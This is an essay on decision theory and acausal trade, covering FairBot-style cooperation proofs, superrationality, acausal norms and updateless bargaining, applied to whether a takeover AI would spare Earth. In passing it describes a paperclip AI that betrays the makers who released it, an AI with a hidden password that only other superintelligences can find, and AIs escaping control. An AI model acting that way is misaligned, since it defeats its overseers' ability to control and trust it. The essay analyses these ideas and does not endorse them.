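Schwarz would object to functional decision theory even if someone solved these problems. In one of his cases, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not perfect. Under functional decision theory, you shouldn't pay, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose to avoid it.

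In another case, a woman knows that having a child would make her miserable. Her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, she would probably not exist, and she prefers a miserable life to none. If she follows the theory too, she has the child and is miserable, while a follower of causal decision theory stays childless and happy.

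*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* objects that this compares people with different problems, because only one of them follows the same theory as her father. It proposes a version where the father always follows the same theory as his child. In that version, the functional theorist is miserable and the causal theorist was never born. Both versions are consistent, but they give opposite results because one keeps the father's theory fixed and the other keeps it the same as his child's. Asking which theory does better therefore raises the same difficulty as the short program.

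Schwarz makes a similar point with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she thinks you would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this version, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. A commenter replied that everyday life often rewards people for being trustworthy and demons like this one are rare. That may be true of everyday life, but nobody has any experience of what agents in other universes reward.

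He also thinks caring about the other player is a simpler way to get cooperation. If the player values her copy's dollars as much as her own, the totals at the earlier payoffs are $6 if both cooperate, $5 if one does, and $2 if neither does. Cooperating is then better whatever the copy does, so a causal decision theorist will cooperate. *A Reaction* answers that this changes the problem instead of solving it. Caring might still be enough for the survivors and the AI, though. An AI that cared slightly about people would spare them out of kindness, as Greenblatt hopes, and not as part of a trade.

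### Good news without influence

Evidential decision theory can justify the trades without claiming that anyone controls a distant agent. The player cooperates with her copy because doing so is evidence that the copy cooperates too, and she needs no view about what would happen if arithmetic were different. An AI could spare Earth on the same grounds, if doing so were strong enough evidence that survivors elsewhere give something in return.

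David Lewis complained that this amounts to managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that Newcomb's problem is a poor test of the complaint, because functional decision theorists also take one box, but not for the sake of the news. Functional decision theorists use the causal formula with a different *K*, from which they remove anything that depends on the output of their decision procedure.

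Isaacs and Levinstein therefore offer a new case. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. They will free John unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he finds out, he sees two lights, one after the other. Each light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads; otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he would make the same choice every time he saw red. He now sees a red light.

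Imagine 200 such prisoners, 100 of whom will be tortured.

| | Red lights seen by the 100 who face torture | Red lights seen by the 100 who go free | Share of red lights that mean torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Everyone who sees red pays | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he faces torture. If he does, he should be only about 87% sure, because payers see more false alarms. Evidential decision theory therefore tells him to pay. But half of the prisoners are tortured whether or not they pay, so paying only makes the red light weaker evidence of torture. Causal and functional decision theory both tell him to keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein make one light bright and the other dim, in a random order, so that the result doesn't depend on disputed views about how to reason when you don't know which round you are in.

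Evidential decision theorists often argue in their defence that an agent can feel her inclination before she acts, so the act gives her no new evidence. This defence doesn't help John, because what matters is whether he actually pays. He might refuse to pay if he also required an option to look best once he had chosen it. Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that rule, partly because it sometimes forbids every option.

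The case shows that good news isn't always worth paying for, but not that every acausal trade is a waste. Pairs of copies who cooperate get more money than pairs who defect, whereas prisoners who pay do no better than those who don't. An evidential decision theorist who wants to trade has to tell these cases apart. Suppose survivors simulated a million people watching an AI's factories approach, and then rescued them. Anyone who saw the factories coming would have more reason for hope, but just as many people would die in the failed branches.

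### Who is doing the choosing

Carlsmith thinks the copy case refutes causal decision theory. In his version, you are a computer program in a simulated room with a whiteboard, and an exact copy of you far away gets the same inputs. You can send the copy a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. You can make a sentence appear on the copy's whiteboard by writing it on yours. If someone offers you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you will fail, whatever you try.

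Suppose you start out 99% sure that the copy will take the thousand. A causal decision theorist then values sending the money at $10,000, because there is a 1% chance that the copy sends a million, and values taking the thousand at $11,000. Carlsmith objects that you should instead expect $1,000,000 if you send the money and $1,000 if you don't.

He accepts that you control what the copy does, and even some of the past. The program's state on Monday already fixes what it will do on Friday. But he believes people can choose freely even in a world where everything follows from earlier causes. If so, on Friday you are free to decide what Monday's program was always going to do. You can't change the past, but you can't change the future in such a world either. He says the sense of control is strongest when the copy matches you whatever you do and for whatever reason. It weakens when the match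 holds only for certain kinds of choice, as it would for most distant agents.

Soares agrees that you should send the money, but not that this involves strange powers. In notes to Carlsmith, he traces the strangeness to the assumption that "you" means one body in one place. He compares the copy case to a quantum coin hidden under your hand. One version of you will see heads and another will see tails, but until you look, there is no fact about which of them you are. He suspects that both copies are likewise you while they see the same things, so that when you write on the board, you write in both places.

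For people who aren't exact copies, Soares distinguishes the whole person from their decision procedure. Two strangers asked to draw a picture will draw different ones, but in a simple game they may both do the same short calculation and make the same move. Soares says neither player then controls the other, because the calculation they share determines both moves. He therefore denies that he, Nate Soares, can control the past, although his decision procedure may have operated then.

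Carlsmith answered that if his procedure were running in a squid-like creature ten light years away, he would still feel that he was controlling something else. He thought Soares's way of speaking was coherent and that they would soon be arguing only about words. That seems right for the two of them, since they would make the same choices. But a causal decision theorist who identifies with a single body disagrees about more than words, because she makes a different choice and takes the thousand.

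### Determinism and the causal view

Schwarz says that when a causal theorist asks what would happen if she took one box, she imagines a possible world in which her decision procedure outputs "one box". She may therefore feel that she, at least, never has to suppose the impossible. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that avoiding this is harder if the laws of nature might be deterministic, so that the state of the world at one time fixes everything that happens later.

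He describes two choices about raising your hand. In the first, you think that a certain set of deterministic laws is more likely than not to be true. You can raise your hand to say that the laws are true or keep it down to say that they are false. You care only about being right, so you should raise it.

The second choice involves *H*, the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with those laws, implies that you raise your hand now. You badly want *H* to be true but would slightly prefer to keep your hand down. Nothing you do today can cause anything in 1900, so by the dominance argument you should keep your hand down.

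No theory can give both answers if it values each option by supposing you take it and averaging over what might then be true. Let *a* be the probability that the laws are true, supposing you raise your hand, and *h* the probability of *H*, supposing you keep it down.

- If you keep your hand down and *H* is true, the laws must be false. So the probability that they are false is at least *h*. Raising your hand is the better bet in the first case only if *a* is greater than that, and therefore greater than *h*.
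- If you raise your hand and the laws are true, *H* must be true. So *H* has a probability of at least *a*. Keeping your hand down is right in the second case, however much you care about *H*, only if raising it doesn't make *H* more probable. So *a* can't be greater than *h*.

The first choice requires you to hold the laws fixed while you imagine acting differently, and the second requires you to hold the past fixed. If the laws are true, you can't meet both requirements.

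According to Elga, a causal theorist could deny one of the two verdicts, say that one of the cases isn't a genuine decision, or let her suppositions include impossible worlds, an approach for which he cites earlier work by Schwarz and others. He thinks each response has its own difficulties and doesn't choose between them, though he remains a causal decision theorist.

His proof weakens the complaint that only logical decision theorists have trouble saying what to hold fixed, but it doesn't show that a distant copy's choice depends on the player's. Causal theorists also run into that trouble in unusual bets about physics, whereas logical decision theorists face it whenever two programs aren't exactly alike.

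### Three meanings of "affect"

Suppose an AI in a failed branch spares Earth, and survivors in another branch give it ten planets. To a causal decision theorist, the AI's act affects Earth in its own branch but nothing in the survivors' branch. The survivors would have made the same decision whatever the AI did. Only people who acted before the branches separated affected both.

An evidential decision theorist can agree with all of that. In her view, an agent helps decide which outcomes are realised only in the sense that its action shows it which kind of reality it lives in. The AI spares Earth because it would rather learn that it lives in a reality where survivors give something in return.

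On the logical view, the AI and the survivors affect each other only through reasoning that they share or that one of them models in the other. Saying that this reasoning affects the outcome means that if it had reached a different conclusion, Earth would be gone and the survivors would have kept their planets. This is a logical counterfactual, so it is only as clear as the rule for which other facts to hold fixed.

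## Whether agents who never meet can make their choices depend on each other

Under logical decision theory, doing a favour for a distant stranger makes sense only if the stranger would have chosen differently had the agent chosen differently. In the toy trade between an agent who values time and one who values space, helping was worthwhile if there was more than a 10% chance that the partner would help if and only if the agent did. More generally, let *p*₁ be the probability that the partner helps if the agent does, and *p*₀ the probability that the partner helps if she doesn't. She should help only if *p*₁ − *p*₀ is more than 0.1, which is the *dependence condition*. A partner who has a 15% chance of helping if she does, and no chance otherwise, meets this condition, but one who is 90% likely to help in either case doesn't. The condition must hold in both directions, because the partner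 has to make the same calculation about her.

### Box fillers, rocks and guesses

Soares gives an example that resembles Newcomb's problem. A stranger shows an agent two boxes, one for $1,000,000 and one for $1,000. He says that she may take either or both, and that he has already decided whether to fill the first box. Nothing suggests that he predicted her choice or cared about it, so a logical decision theorist takes both boxes.

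She also defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's "move" is the same whatever she does. With the payoffs used earlier, she gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating.

Soares allows one case in which a player should cooperate with rocks. Suppose a tenth of her opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with players who cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. If she cooperates with everyone, including rocks, she gets $3 from each opponent. If she exploits the rocks, she gets $5 from each of them and at most $1 from each of the others, which averages at most $1.40. She should therefore cooperate with rocks as long as they make up less than half of her opponents. Soares doubts that the universe contains many agents who punish people for exploiting rocks.

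In his most important example, an AI that wants paperclips is still under its makers' control. They examine its code, which they only partly understand, and decide there is a 50% chance it would give them half the universe if they released it. A quarter of the universe on average seems better than they can expect from the next team's AI, so they let it out. Much later, when the AI controls everything, it considers whether they would have kept it locked up if it had been the kind of AI that cheats. It finds that they were only guessing and would have released it anyway, so it keeps the whole universe and makes twice as many paperclips as it would have by sharing.

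The makers may generally release trustworthy AIs more often than treacherous ones, and still have been certain to release this one whatever it was going to do. Even a tiny chance that their decision depended on its future behaviour might be reason enough for the AI to give up one star system, which Soares puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. But 10⁻²⁴ is roughly the chance of a coin landing heads 80 times in a row, and he guesses that a superintelligence willing to use a star's worth of resources to study people could rule out a chance that small.

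The AI could also make itself trustworthy to only some partners. Soares imagines an AI with what amounts to a hidden password. It cooperates with anyone who can read its code well enough to find the password, a group that includes alien superintelligences but not its makers.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of the condition. In their model, each player submits a program, and each program receives some signal about the other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, whatever program she submits, she could replace it with one that sends the same signal but makes any move she likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only stable outcomes in which neither randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The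 proof is that a player whose partner cooperates can swap in a program that defects, and the partner still cooperates because the signal hasn't changed.

### Minds in another's logical past

A superintelligence can work out what its makers did and why, so its choice can depend on theirs. Its makers are in its logical past and can't work out what it will do, so they can at best forecast its behaviour from that of similar AIs. If they would have made the same forecast whether or not this particular AI was going to reciprocate, the dependence condition fails, however accurate such forecasts usually are.

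In Matolcsi's proposal, the AI is in the weaker position because it has to decide during the takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant survivors.

A player who can't predict another's choice can sometimes rely on the other player to work out what it would have done. Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, each write a program to play for them, and a fair coin then decides which game the programs play. On heads, the programs can't see each other's code, and each may give up $100 so that the other receives $200. On tails, they can read each other's code and must agree on how to split $1,000. Ann's program gives up the $100 on heads. On tails, it works out what Ben's program would have done on heads. If Ben's program would have given up the $100, Ann's splits the money equally. Otherwise, it insists on $700.

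Ben's program then does best by cooperating, as long as it prefers $300 to no agreement. If it cooperates, Ben gets $100 on heads and $500 on tails, an average of $300. If it defects, he gets $200 and $300, an average of $250. Ann averages $300 in both cases. The negotiation depends on the move made blindly, which is logically earlier.

This only works if enough money is at stake in the later game. If the blind game happens with probability *p*, Ann's program has to demand an extra 200*p*/(1 − *p*) dollars in the later game to leave her no worse off when Ben's program defects. At *p* = 5/6 the extra demand is $1,000, which is all the money at stake, but Ann's equal share is already $500, so she can take only $500 more. The programs can also read each other's code in the later game, which agents in separate universes can't do.

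### Simulation

The most direct way for an agent to make its choice depend on another agent's is to simulate that agent and see what it does. The simulated choice is then logically earlier than the simulating agent's own. If two agents try to simulate each other, each choice has to come before the other, and they start an endless chain of simulations.

Oesterheld's program ends the chain of simulations by sometimes cooperating without simulating its partner. This takes little computation when the programs are a few lines long, but when the players are civilisations, each simulation in the chain has to reproduce a whole civilisation's thinking. An agent could simulate just the part of her partner that makes the decision, but she would first have to know which part that was.

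She would also have to know whom to simulate. There are far more possible civilisations than any computer could simulate, and for every one that would reward her for doing something, there may be another that would reward her for not doing it. If only the larger side can simulate the other, the smaller side must again guess what the larger one will do.

Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, argues that agents should reason about each other with proofs rather than simulations. A proof about what a computation does can be much shorter than the computation, and two proofs can refer to each other without looping forever.

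### Proof

A FairBot is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because, by Löb's theorem, each can prove that the other will. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that this works even if different people wrote the two programs.

1. If there is a proof of *B*, the first program finds it and cooperates, so *A* is true. In the same way, if there is a proof of *A*, then *B* is true.
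2. So if there are proofs of both statements, both are true.
3. Anyone who has a proof of "*A* and *B*" can get a proof of each from it.
4. So if there is a proof of "*A* and *B*", then "*A* and *B*" is true.
5. These four steps use only the text of the programs and some elementary logic, so the programs' own logical system can prove step 4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".
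6. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

Step 5 relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be the sentence "If there is a proof of *S*, then *A* and *B*." Suppose there is a proof of *S*. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that the proof exists. Combining this with *S*, it can prove "*A* and *B*", which is then true by step 4. So if there is a proof of *S*, then *A* and *B*. This conditional is *S* itself, so we have proved *S*. Since there is now a proof of *S*, *A* and *B* are both true.

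The proof comes before both choices in logical time, but an agent that stops searching for it too soon won't find it. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two FairBots with a limit on proof length will both cooperate if the limit is high enough, and both defect if it is too low for them to complete any proof.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. CupodBot reverses FairBot's rule and cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped, even though CupodBot's rule sounds more generous. The table shows the outcomes when the limit on proof length is high enough. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the left-hand program's move comes first.

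| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| **CupodBot** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, and verified every step with the proof checker Lean. They argue that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so mirror-image programs like these must make opposite moves against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate. Two agents that are both willing to cooperate can therefore fail to do so because one looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, while the other looks for a proof of defection.

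FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as the table's first column shows, even though it could defect without losing that program's cooperation. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against a program that always cooperates, but cooperates with FairBot and with itself. PrudentBot comes closer than FairBot to checking the dependence condition, because it also checks what its opponent would do against a different program.

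The extra check requires PrudentBot to prove that FairBot defects against a defector. To do this, it must prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails, and that proof may be longer than the search itself. The original PrudentBot has no limit on proof length and uses a stronger logic for this check. Duclaux and colleagues find that when PrudentBot does have a limit, whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

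Agents who cooperate by proof can be quite different. FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or different logical systems, provided that those systems share a suitable core. CliqueBot, an older program, cooperates only with exact copies of its own code, so two versions with trivial differences defect against each other. But each FairBot must still have the other's code. A civilisation could work out what a FairBot in another universe would do without ever contacting it, since the answer is a logical fact. It would also need a reason to think that its partner decides like a FairBot, and that the partner thinks the same of it.

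### How much the players need to know

Programs may not need each other's whole code to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight programs, including FairBot, partial information about which of the eight they were facing. Each program cooperated if the probability it assigned to facing a program it would knowingly cooperate with met a set threshold. With a threshold of 50%, all the programs could cooperate stably once information about how programs behave removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent, or once information about how their code is written removed 7%. With a threshold of 80%, information about behaviour had to remove 48% of the uncertainty, and at 47% the only stable outcome was mutual defection. With a threshold of 100%, programs needed to know exactly which opponent they were facing.

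They also simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. Every population ended up cooperating above these thresholds, and none did below them. The sharp thresholds depend partly on assuming one answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appears when programs have a lot of information about each other, but there is no single cut-off.

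This is encouraging for agents who know each other imperfectly, but it doesn't obviously help agents who can never meet. In the experiment, even a weak signal came from the opponent's actual program, so a different program would usually have sent a different signal. A distant civilisation's guess about what kinds of agents exist would be the same whatever any one of those agents did, so in the model it would be a signal with no information.

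Experiments with language models have a similar limitation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to read the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and say which would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with gibberish. If two players could predict each other this well and responded in kind, cooperating would be the better choice, since that requires only about 71% accuracy at these payoffs. But these strategies weren't predicting the model in return.

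In a second experiment, models wrote programs to play against each other and could rewrite them after seeing the other's last program and the results. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round of writing, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon found that simple variants of tit-for-tat were hard to beat. They had a record of earlier games, which worked about as well as reading code and was easier to use. Agents in separate universes have no such record. Even with one, cooperation wasn't guaranteed, because populations of models told to avoid deception and populations told to use it were both stable.

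### A small computation that both parties consult

In the account of Vladimir Nesov, who has written about acausal trade on LessWrong for many years, agents coordinate through a *contract*, a computation much smaller than any of them. Each agent gives the contract some influence over its actions, and the contract computes what each agent should do in the situations they might face. Nesov thinks it is a mistake to picture two huge minds trying to understand each other.

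Since both parties consult the same computation, they get the same answer. Nesov points out that 23 + 17 is 40 no matter who works it out or why. A large agent can decide whether to follow a contract, but it can't change its result. Laws, social norms and moral principles work in a similar way, governing a narrow part of what many different people do.

The contract is logically earlier than both parties' actions, and it is small enough for a weak mind to run. This would solve the problem facing a mind in another's logical past, since people who couldn't predict a superintelligence might still work out the conclusion of a rule that it also consults. Nesov adds that the parties must give the contract influence over their actions before they look at its conclusion, because an agent who runs it first and obeys only if she likes the result isn't letting it determine her action.

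In one discussion, a sceptic kept asking how anyone could know that a "giant messy agent" would follow the contract rather than laugh at those who wasted resources on it. People who can communicate can inspect the contract, and the representative sent to carry it out, before they hand anything over, but distant agents have nothing to inspect. Nesov answered that the contract doesn't need information about any particular agent because it reasons about a whole class of them. It might, for example, call for a sacrifice only if enough members of the class are likely to take part. The sceptic found this too abstract to settle even a simple case.

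I think a narrower form of the objection survives. Suppose a contract is a computation that outputs "help", meaning that its parties should do each other favours, if it predicts that at least a tenth of them will obey. A single cheat among a billion parties makes no noticeable difference to that prediction. She can work out that the output will be "help", receive the others' favours and do none herself. She has a reason to obey only if many others are reasoning as she does, so that they would cheat too if she did. The parties can therefore use a shared computation to learn what to do, but they need some further link between them to make obedience worthwhile. It is also unclear how agents who have never communicated would settle on the same contract. Nesov suggests that they would give some influence to a great many simple contracts at once.

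### Similarity of reasoning

Agents who reason alike may not need prediction, proof or a contract to make their choices depend on each other. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a version of Hofstadter's experiment in which twenty people who think in similar ways each receive a letter. Each can either give $2 to every other participant or take $5 for herself. Each gets $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes. Giving costs a participant $5, so it is worthwhile if her choice means that at least three more of the other 19 will probably give too.

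Suppose that the universe, or a collection of universes, is large enough to contain many such people. One of them cares only about reducing suffering, and lives where little suffering is left. She can either reduce it by one more unit or create 100 units of what others value, such as art and science. Somewhere else, an art lover lives among plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If they think alike and each helps the other's cause, both give up little and gain a lot.

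Most strangers think nothing like her, but Oesterheld argues that their number makes up for this. If there are ten trillion agents and 99.99% of them are unaffected by this kind of reasoning, a billion remain. If her decision to help raises each one's chance of helping by one percentage point, she can expect ten million more of them to help. Those she helps don't need to be able to repay her, because the agents who help her may be ones she could never reach.

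No agent's choice comes before another's in this picture. What comes first in logical time is the pattern of reasoning they share.

Oesterheld recognises several limits to superrational cooperation. An agent's reasons for acting are evidence only about others who might act for the same reasons, so it is pointless to cooperate superrationally with nineteen people who all dismiss the idea. She also cannot make an exception for herself. If a player named Dennis decides that everyone except Dennis should give, the players who reason as he does will each exempt themselves too.

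Learning what others will choose can also make an agent's own choice less informative about theirs. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a postal worker who reads the participants' replies has learned to predict them almost perfectly. He tells a woman who is about to post her decision to give that 18 of the other 19 will take. Her own choice is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so she decides to take instead. The others have heard much the same from him, which is why nearly all of them take. The prediction has become part of each player's logical past, and they all end up poorer than if they had not heard it.

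Some agents might instead tend to do the opposite of what she does. Oesterheld thinks such agents would be rare, and he shows that the harm they could do is limited. If Ann always does the opposite of Ben, and Ben the opposite of Carol, then Ann always does the same as Carol. In a large group, negative links therefore mostly cancel out, while positive links can all add up.

The weakest point is the 1%, which is an illustration and not an estimate. Part of any such figure may also be correlation that logical decision theory doesn't count. Oesterheld imagines someone who thinks that 0.1% of the agents who consider the matter decide to help, and who raises this estimate slightly on learning that one of them did. An evidential decision theorist can count that whole change, but a logical decision theorist can count only the part that comes from shared reasoning, which may be close to zero for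 a mind with a different history and different goals. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory can go with almost any goals, so a paperclip maximiser and a civilisation could reason alike about whether to help others when doing so takes few resources. But accepting the same general theory would not be enough. Soares's paperclip maximiser, for example, keeps the whole universe because it accepts logical decision theory.

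### Norms that anyone could derive

In 2023 Critch proposed replacing trades between pairs of civilisations with something closer to ordinary morality, which he calls *acausal normalcy*. A civilisation could work out what nearly all reflective civilisations would agree to and do that, instead of looking for a single partner with particular wants. He thinks moral philosophers have been doing something like this for a long time. His main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's fence or a country's border, which nobody should cross without the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth.

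Critch uses Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem with a six-line proof, to address the apparent circularity in this reasoning, where each civilisation's support for a norm depends on the others' support. Suppose civilisations will uphold a norm whenever they can verify that the norm would hold if it verifiably held. By the lemma, they will then uphold it.

The civilisations uphold the norm if they can verify that it would hold if it verifiably held. This conditional is trivially true if the norm holds. So if the norm verifiably holds, the conditional is verifiable too, and the civilisations uphold the norm, which proves the conditional. The civilisations can follow this proof themselves, so they verify the conditional and uphold the norm.

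Here the argument for the norm is logically earlier than the choice of every civilisation that works through it. Working through the argument takes much less effort than simulation, and no civilisation needs to know exactly which others exist. But the lemma applies to any norm, good or bad, that civilisations are willing to uphold on these terms. It can't show that they are willing, or that they would choose boundaries. Critch's reason for choosing boundaries is that living things everywhere must have them, so many civilisations would think of them independently.

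A commenter asked why civilisations wouldn't simply merge their goals into one, and suggested that most members of this society might be AIs that had escaped their makers' control. Critch answered that merging raises its own questions about boundaries. The parties have to decide whether to add their preferences together or combine them another way, and what to do about a member who deliberately exaggerates its own.

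Cheating is a problem here too. If other civilisations would respect boundaries whatever a certain AI did, that AI could violate boundaries without losing their cooperation. It has a reason to comply only if its own reasoning is linked to theirs. Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey these norms automatically, and he says the norms don't solve the problem of keeping AI safe.

### The child and the fireman

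Suppose an AI takes over here and spares us because somebody elsewhere gives it something in return. People who discuss such rescues disagree about whether we would have helped bring this one about by being willing to do the same for others if we had been the survivors.

Sceptics say that we would be like a child who claims some of the credit for her rescue from a burning house because she would have done the same in the fireman's place. The fireman would have come anyway. If kind aliens traded with an AI to save us, Soares would see no need to invoke decision theory, since the aliens' compassion would be enough to explain the rescue.

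The other side can reply that some potential rescuers are more similar to us. Survivors whose history separated from ours a few decades ago would include people who had read the same arguments and weighed them in the same way. If we conclude that paying isn't worth it, they probably will too, and then nobody will rescue us. Our decision about whether to pay and theirs would both result from the same reasoning.

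The dependence condition suggests how to divide the credit for our rescue between strangers' kindness and our own willingness to pay for others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody pays for our rescue if people like us are willing to pay, and a 20% chance if we aren't, because kind strangers might do it regardless. Then two thirds of the 30% comes from the strangers' kindness and one third from our willingness. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the two real chances are equal, being willing to pay for others is still generous, but it doesn't improve our own chances.

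## Whether to bargain as if the logical facts were still unknown

Suppose safe AI is so hard that almost every branch fails, leaving few survivors to bargain for anyone's rescue. Before people knew how hard the problem was, it could still have turned out to be easy, and then survivors would have had plenty of planets to offer. Some people hope that an AI would keep a bargain with these hypothetical survivors, even after learning that they could never have existed. The AI would have to be *updateless*, which means following the policy that looked best before it learned some piece of information, in this case the logical fact that safe AI is so hard.

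### A bet on a digit of pi

The standard puzzle is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she pays you $10,000, provided she predicts that you would have given her the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she explains the rules and asks you for the money.

In the logical version, she uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. She pays if it is odd and asks for money if it is even. The digit is 8, so she asks.

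Before you work out the digit, you give each result a 50% chance, and the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Refusing to pay is worth $0. Once you know that the digit is 8, paying loses you $100. If you are less certain, and *h* is your probability that the digit is even, a policy of paying has an expected value of (1 − *h*) × 10,000 − *h* × 100 dollars, which stays positive until you are about 99% sure that the digit is even.

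Ignoring what you have learned can be sensible in more ordinary situations. *Embedded Agency* describes a game in which Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. She loses nothing if she shows a low card. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% and she loses only 25 cents a game. An updateless Alice therefore keeps a low card hidden even after she has seen that it is low.

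Alice might have drawn the other card, but the digit could only have been 8. The difficulty, as *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* states it, is that to a program that has worked out the digit, the predictor might as well be asking for money because 2 + 2 = 4.

One commenter doubted that the logical version is well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to decide whether you would have paid if you had checked it and found it to be even, but checking would have shown you that it was odd. Another participant suggested that the predictor should accept whichever conclusion about you has the shorter proof, much as Demski's model of logical time holds fixed whatever has the shorter proof. The reply was that some digits might themselves have very short proofs, and it is unclear why you should lose $10,000 because of that.

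### A deal between the easy world and the hard world

The same calculation applies to civilisations. Suppose safe AI is equally likely to be easy, in which case humans end up in control, or hard, in which case an AI does. Under the deal, humans in control would turn ten planets into paperclips, and an AI in control would give up one planet by sparing Earth, which humans value as much as a thousand ordinary planets. The table shows what the deal is worth by each side's own values, measured in planets.

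| | Before anyone knows | If safe AI is easy | If safe AI is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| By human values | +495 | −10 | +1,000 |
| By the AI's values | +4.5 | +10 | −1 |

This seems far better than trading between branches. When the survivors' branch weight was 2⁻¹⁰⁰, they had to offer about 10³⁰ planets for one. Here the AI weighs the two cases by how likely they seemed at the start, and since they seemed equally likely, any offer above one planet is enough. Even if the AI had started out 99% sure that safe AI was hard to build, it would have wanted only a little over 99 planets.

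But whoever is in control always loses by carrying out the logical deal. The deal is between the AI that wins if safe AI is hard and the humans who win if it is easy, and only one of these exists, apart from a negligible weight of freak branches. If safe AI is hard, the AI gives up a planet and gets no paperclips in return. If it is easy, the humans make ten planets' worth of paperclips without saving anyone. In a trade between quantum branches, by contrast, the survivors' paperclips and the spared Earth both exist.

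A commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* explained that an observation, such as how a coin landed, may show you only where you are among the things that exist, while a logical fact can show you which things exist at all.

The people on Earth do exist in the hard world and would be very glad if the AI kept the deal, but they have nothing to offer it in return. Wei Dai, the computer engineer who first proposed updateless decision theory, describes a puzzle with the same feature in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. If the millionth digit of pi is odd, a paperclip maximiser controls a universe that can produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it is even, a staple maximiser controls one that can produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The digit is odd, but the staple maximiser still turns up and asks for control, because both of them would have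 agreed to hand over the universe before they knew the digit.

Before they know the digit, the deal gives each of them an even chance of getting 10²⁰ of what it wants, instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰. Once they know it, the one in control can only lose by trading and the other has nothing to offer, so the bargain fails whatever the digit is. One commenter first argued that the paperclip maximiser should keep everything, then decided that this couldn't be right, and was still confused after changing their mind twice more.

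### Reasons to keep the deal anyway

One argument for paying starts with an AI that has to write a program to face the predictor in its place. The AI will keep any winnings, but it can't calculate the digit in time. The program can, but this doesn't help, because the predictor asks for money only if the digit is even. The AI therefore only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. Saying yes amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI willing to bet on digits of pi should accept. The commenter who proposed this argument added that an AI with a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing, so an AI that faces the predictor itself should also pay, even if it knows the digit.

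The argument is convincing about what to write while the digit is unknown. It is less convincing about what to do afterwards, since it assumes that the two must match. People today are in the same position as the AI that writes the program, because they don't know how hard it is to build safe AI. They would like any AI they build to keep the deal if it turns out to be hostile. But if an AI is hostile, its makers failed to give it the goals they wanted, so they can hardly count on having given it the habit of keeping the deal.

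Another reason to pay is that there are many digits. If a hundred predictors each use a different one, and about half the digits are odd, someone who always pays will gain about

50 × $10,000 − 50 × $100 = $495,000.

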